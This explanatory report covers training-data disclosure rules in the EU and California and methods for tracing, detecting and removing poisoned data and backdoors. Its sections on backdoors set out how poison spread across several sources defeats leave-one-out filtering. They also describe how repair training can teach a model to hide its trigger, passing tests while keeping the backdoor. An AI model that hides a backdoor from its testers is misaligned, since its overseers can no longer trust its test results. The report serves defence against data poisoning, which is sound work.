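Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data. The summary is meant to make training data more transparent and help people exercise their rights, especially under copyright and privacy law. Providers must follow a template that the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls a "common minimal baseline".

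The EU has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, models that were on the market before the rule took effect have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's global annual revenue, whichever is greater. The Commission can act on complaints and on alerts from a panel of scientists, but it will not audit the data itself.

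Few companies had published the required summaries of their training content before enforcement was close. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz's *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) found five by 12 January 2026. AIAL, an Irish research group that grades the summaries, found 39 by 7 August and 80 by early December.

In December the group also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but didn't have one, according to AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*. The list is preliminary, partly because it isn't always clear when a new version counts as a separate model. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which might not need its own if it is based on Luna. The EU's AI Office was investigating compliance.

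The best grades went mostly to smaller developers. Models from the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative all got an A+ for usefulness, while those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all got a D+. AIAL complained in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that most providers named Common Crawl without giving the version. None had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them.

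OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated the day before the model's release in the EU. It is seven pages long and has far less detail than an investigator looking for tampered data would need.

| Subject | What OpenAI published | What an investigator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | An exact count at each stage of curation |
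| Common Crawl | The name | Which releases OpenAI used, and a hash of each file |
| OpenAI's own crawl | Broad categories of website | The address, date and hash of each page |
| Private datasets | That it obtained some from third parties | The supplier and version of each one |
| Synthetic data | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, plus other models it doesn't name | Each model's exact version and instructions |

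### California's AB 2013

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data before they release a generative AI system to Californians. The law also covers systems released since the start of 2022, and it applies to people and companies that substantially modify somebody else's system as well as those that build their own. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, counts 12 subjects the summary must cover, including the datasets' sources or owners, whether the developer bought them, and when it collected them. The law has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to rely on its general law against unfair business practices to enforce it.

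Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. It argues that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, and that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial list of sources. California replies that the law requires only general facts that help people compare products. A judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026, and a federal appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that decision on 18 November. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and developers still had to comply.

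The first disclosures were brief. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reported in January that OpenAI and Anthropic had given broad descriptions and left out details of particular datasets. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in a few paragraphs. The *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) from Inflection AI, a smaller developer, goes through the subjects one by one, but it also describes the company's sources in general terms, as public, licensed and proprietary data.

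OpenAI's two disclosures are hard to reconcile. In its California disclosure, the company says it started collecting data in about 2018. In its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra, it dates its crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the use of older archived pages, but OpenAI doesn't give one in either document.

### Why a summary can't reveal tampering

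If somebody had added the 250 documents from the gibberish experiment to GPT-6 Astra's training data, OpenAI could have published the same summary. Those documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or at most 0.000004% of a dataset with more than 10 trillion. Under the EU template, OpenAI could have added another trillion tokens without ticking a different box.

The summaries also depend on what the developer knows. If a company hasn't noticed that a file was altered, its description of the dataset will be wrong, even if it is honest. Regulators can check whether the company filled in every section, but they have no independent record of the data to compare with its answers.

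More detail would help investigators, but a complete list of the websites in a training set could also show attackers where to plant false text or which domains to buy when they lapse.

The developer could add evidence without publishing the list by including the root of a hash tree of its training data in the summary. The root would take up one line and reveal nothing about the contents. If the model later gave a dangerous dose, an investigator with access to the developer's files could use the root to check whether they had changed since the summary was published. The root wouldn't show that the data was accurate or that the developer had trained on it.

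## Tracing and removing tampered data

Suppose the online pharmacy's chatbot starts recommending double the safe dose of a painkiller. Signed records may show that no file changed after it arrived, but one of the sources could have been bad from the start. If the pharmacy labelled every example with its source, it can test each source's examples as a group, remove the group responsible and retrain. Without those labels, it has to look for the bad examples one at a time.

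### Testing one source at a time

Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017), turned this idea into an automatic filter. Until then, people had mainly used provenance records to investigate an attack after the damage was done. The filter works before the model goes into use:

1. Group the examples by something the attacker can't easily fake, such as the device or user account they came from.
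2. Train one model on all the data and another on everything except one group.
3. Score both models on a set of trusted examples.
4. If the model trained without the group scores higher, remove the group permanently. Then test the next one.

Say the pharmacy is using data from three sources to train a model that sorts doses into safe and unsafe. A pharmacist has checked the answers to 200 test questions.

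| Source tested | Correct answers with it | Correct answers without it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public website | 164 | 160 | Keep |
| Labelling firm | 164 | 182 | Remove |
| Support tickets | 182 | 172 | Keep |

The last row starts from 182 because the labelling firm's data has already gone.

The rule is crude, because it would also have removed the website if the score without it had been 165, a difference of one answer. Baracaldo and colleagues added a threshold in their follow-up paper, which used factory sensors. They measured 20 times how much the score changed when they left out data known to be good, then removed a source only if its effect exceeded the average change by more than one standard deviation. If those changes follow a bell curve, this test would still remove about one in six good sources.

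Testing whole groups of examples makes the damage easier to see than testing single examples, and it takes far fewer training runs. But with thousands of sources, leaving out any one may make no visible difference. In that case, the follow-up suggests picking 10 to 20 other sources at random and training on them with and without the suspected source, repeating this several times.

### How well the filter worked

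The 2017 experiments used simulated devices and a simple classifier with two categories, so random guessing would be right half the time. The attackers swapped labels and moved their examples closer to the wrong category. This table gives the classifier's accuracy when each device contributed 50 examples. The third column gives the accuracy with an older method that tests examples individually.

| Devices compromised | No filter | Testing single examples | Testing whole devices | Clean data only |
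|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 30% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 92.5% |
| 70% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 91.4% |

When one device in ten was compromised, the provenance filter did worse than no filter, probably because it excluded honest devices. It helped much more when the attack was larger. The 83.3% figure looks like an outlier, since in a similar test with 100 examples per device the filter gave no improvement once half the devices were compromised. With the threshold added, the follow-up reported some improvement even with 70% of devices compromised.

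The filter also needs a reasonable amount of trusted data. In a test with 200 poisoned examples, using the filter was better than using none only with at least 120 trusted examples, and it took about 280 for the model to come close to the accuracy of one trained on clean data.

### When no source is trusted

A developer with no trusted examples has to test the model on suspect data. Baracaldo and colleagues randomly split each source's data between training and testing. When they assess a source, they leave its data out of both training and testing.

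A suspect source has to be left out of the test data as well as the training data. Otherwise, the test would still contain the source's false examples, and a model that had never seen them would be marked wrong for giving the right answers. In Baracaldo and colleagues' simulation of this problem, removing a bad source from only the training data seemed to lower accuracy from 82% to 78%, so the filter would have kept the source. When they also removed it from the test data, accuracy rose to 93%.

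One bad source can still hide another. In a simulation in the follow-up, device B supplied false examples that a model got "right" only if it had also trained on device A's false examples. Leaving out A's data then lowered the measured accuracy from 89% to 78%, which made that data look legitimate. The filter could still detect B from its own data, so Baracaldo and colleagues recommend rechecking every cleared source whenever the filter catches another. With 100 sources, that could mean thousands of training runs instead of 100. This version of the filter also stopped helping once a quarter of the data was poisoned.

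### Why backdoors pass

All of this assumes that bad data lowers the score, but a backdoor doesn't have to. The poisoned agents described earlier did as well as clean ones on standard tests. If a supplier sends the pharmacy 10,000 accurate answers and 50 poisoned ones, leaving that supplier out will probably make the model worse, so the filter will keep all of the supplier's data, including the poisoned answers. The more useful the accurate answers are, the less likely the filter is to remove the poisoned ones.

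The method works better once somebody has seen the bad behaviour, because the pharmacy can then measure that behaviour directly. It could ask each test model about the painkiller 100 times and count the dangerous answers. If the count fell from 60 to 2 when the pharmacy left out the labelling firm's data, that would be strong evidence against the firm, even if the general score hadn't changed.

An attacker could defeat this test by putting poisoned documents in several sources. Suppose a backdoor needs about 250 documents and the attacker plants 300 in each of three sources. Leaving out any one source still leaves 600, so the backdoor works every time and the test doesn't flag any of the sources. The pharmacy would have to test combinations of sources, and the number of combinations grows very quickly as sources are added.

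### Starting from a few confirmed examples

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with a few examples an investigator has confirmed as poisoned or clean, then looks for others like them. It does not use overall accuracy. The method is designed for poisoned images that have correct labels and only tiny pixel changes. In an earlier study the paper cites, 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of such images.

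SAGE uses a neural network, trained on a separate set of photographs, to turn each image into a list of numbers. It then compares that list with the lists for the confirmed examples:

poison score = total weight of the confirmed poisons ÷ total weight of all confirmed examples

Each confirmed example has a weight of exp(τ × similarity), where τ sets how strongly the closest matches dominate. If τ is 10, and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to each of two confirmed poisons and 0.5 to each of 20 clean images, its score is:

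2e⁹ ÷ (2e⁹ + 20e⁵) ≈ 0.85

SAGE removes anything that scores 0.5 or more, so it would remove this image even though the clean examples outnumber the poisoned ones ten to one.

The main experiments also used two confirmed poisons and 20 clean images. They were run on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 small photographs in ten categories, with 500 poisoned to make a model misclassify one chosen picture. Across three kinds of attack, SAGE found between 480 and 500 of the poisoned images on average. It also removed between about 270 and 510 clean images, which made up 35% to 51% of its removals. That false-alarm rate is high, but SAGE removed at most 2% of the dataset in total. The attacks worked in 15% to 100% of trials before cleaning and in 0% to 5% after.

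SAGE performed worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories. It found 126 of 250 poisoned images and wrongly removed 61 clean ones, but the attack's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%.

Han and colleagues also tested four backdoors on CIFAR-10, each planted with 500 poisoned images:

| Backdoor | Success before cleaning | Success after SAGE | Ordinary accuracy before | Ordinary accuracy after |
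|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 13% | 95.2% | 92.8% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 27% | 94.7% | 94.9% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 34% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 46% | 94.7% | 94.7% |

A filter based on ordinary accuracy would have had almost no evidence to use here. SAGE weakened all four backdoors, but they still worked 13% to 46% of the time, which is far too often for a system that anyone relies on. A rival method, FLARE, reduced the success rates to between 5% and 10%, but the resulting model was right only about half the time on ordinary images.

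SAGE needs two confirmed poisons to start with, and these are hard to find because people are so bad at spotting them. It also assumes that the remaining poison resembles the confirmed examples. Han and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who makes the poisoned images different from one another. They also tested it only on images, so it may not work on text.

Source labels could make SAGE's false alarms less of a problem. If 500 poisoned images all came from a supplier that provided 2,000 images, SAGE would flag at least a quarter of that supplier's images and perhaps 1% of everyone else's. The developer could then drop the supplier and restore most of the other flagged images.

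### Inspecting the finished model

A company that downloads a finished model usually has no training data to filter. TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme on backdoors, spent several years studying ways to examine the model itself. Reese and colleagues report that its evaluators built 19,264 models for tasks such as recognising images, answering questions and detecting malware. Roughly half had backdoors. Research teams submitted detectors, which the evaluators ran on models the teams had not seen.

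The two approaches that did best were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis trains a classifier to recognise statistical differences between the weights of clean and backdoored models. Trigger inversion searches for a pattern that would make the model give a particular wrong answer. The scores below are AUCs. An AUC is the chance that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a random backdoored model than to a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

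| Approach | Type of model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis | Malware detection, three rounds | 0.72 to 0.99 |
| Weight analysis | Finding objects in images | 0.75 |
| Weight analysis | Language tasks, one round | 0.95 |
| Trigger inversion | Image classification, best team in each round | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Trigger inversion | Language tasks, best team in each of five rounds | 0.92 to 0.95 |
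| Trigger inversion | Large language models, one round | 1.00 |

The perfect score for large language models is the least convincing number in the table because it comes from a test set of 12 models whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. Each model was trained to give a fixed response to a fixed phrase, and it would often complete the phrase when the evaluators typed the first word. When they tried the four best detectors on models with less reliable backdoors, the worst of the four did little better than guessing. Such backdoors are a realistic threat, since even the strongest one in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* worked in only about half of individual attempts.

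False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. A clean model can learn a shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, that behaves much like a trigger. The number of false alarms depends on where the user sets the threshold, so it can't be worked out from an AUC alone. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If a company used it to check 1,000 downloaded models, one of which had a backdoor, it would probably flag that one, but somebody would have to pick it out from about 100 false alarms.

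Weight analysis also became less effective as models grew, and Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem. Tracing data sources is still worthwhile for a developer who has the training data, even if the finished model passes inspection.

### The recall of LAION-5B

Once other people have copies of a dataset, finding the bad data in it is not enough. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found 3,226 suspected images of child sexual abuse through the links in LAION-5B, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media. LAION faced the same task as a maintainer who finds poisoned data in a published dataset, although this was not data poisoning, since there is no sign that anyone planted the links to influence a model.

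LAION had filtered the list for illegal content before releasing it, but someone answering a researcher's question on Discord had warned that "there's no guarantee all of them are out", 404 Media later reported. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), the Stanford report, matched images against hashes of known abuse material, and used classifiers and searches for similar images to find new candidates.

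LAION took down LAION-5B and LAION-400M the day before the Stanford report came out. The Stanford team and its partners also reported the original links to law enforcement (Fortune, 2023). The cleaned list took eight months to produce, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The Decoder reports that LAION removed 2,236 links, or about one in every 2.5 million entries, including the 1,008 from the Stanford report. Many of the images had probably gone offline already.

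LAION could remove individual entries because each one had its own web address. It matched those addresses against lists from British and Canadian child-protection groups. LAION says the lists covered material the groups knew of up to July 2024. The new version could still link to illegal images missing from those lists. LAION also removed some private data that Human Rights Watch had identified.

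LAION had no control over existing copies of the list. People who held the old list did not have to delete the bad links, and LAION could not check who did. Those who had downloaded the linked pictures needed to delete those files too.

The recall did not change the weights of models already trained on the old list, such as Stable Diffusion. The Stanford report made recommendations for altering such models and for the sites that host them, but developers and hosts could choose whether to follow its advice.

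### Retraining or forgetting

The most dependable way to remove the influence of tampered data is to retrain the model without it. How much work this takes depends on the stage of training at which the data was used. If it was in a fine-tuning set, the developer can go back to the model saved before fine-tuning and retrain from there.

Poisoned pretraining data is much more expensive to deal with. Developers save copies of a model during pretraining, so in principle they could restart from the last copy made before the first poisoned document. But if 250 poisoned documents are scattered randomly through the data, the first will appear on average after about 1/251 of the run, or 0.4%, so the developer would have to repeat nearly all of it. Retraining fails if copies of the poisoned documents remain in the data under another source's label, or if the data still includes synthetic examples that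 a model wrote from them.

Removing a backdoor from an existing model takes less computing than retraining the model from scratch. One method in the TrojAI programme, called selective amnesia, first trains the model on clean examples with random labels until it loses both its normal skill and the backdoor. It then restores the skill with a small set of correctly labelled examples. The developer doesn't need to know what triggers the backdoor.

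TrojAI scored such repairs with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (fall in attack success ÷ attack success before) × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

A repair that cut attack success from 80% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81% would remove 75% of the attack's success and keep 90% of the accuracy, for a fidelity score of 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68. On classifiers for street signs, one team reduced attack success to 7% while keeping accuracy at 96% by correcting the model's internal signals as it runs. Language models were much harder to repair. The highest fidelity on the language-model leaderboard was 0.52, and after that repair the triggers still worked 66% of the time on average.

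Trying to repair a model can also make a backdoor harder to find. Reese and colleagues cite experiments in which developers tried to correct a model by training it on inputs designed to provoke its bad behaviour. In some cases the model instead learned to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it behaved well in tests but kept the backdoor.

Some researchers conclude that nobody can yet be certain a repaired model is clean. A developer who retrains a model can at least check the records to confirm that the bad source is no longer in the data. After a repair, the main evidence is that the model passes its tests, but it may well have passed the same tests before the repair.
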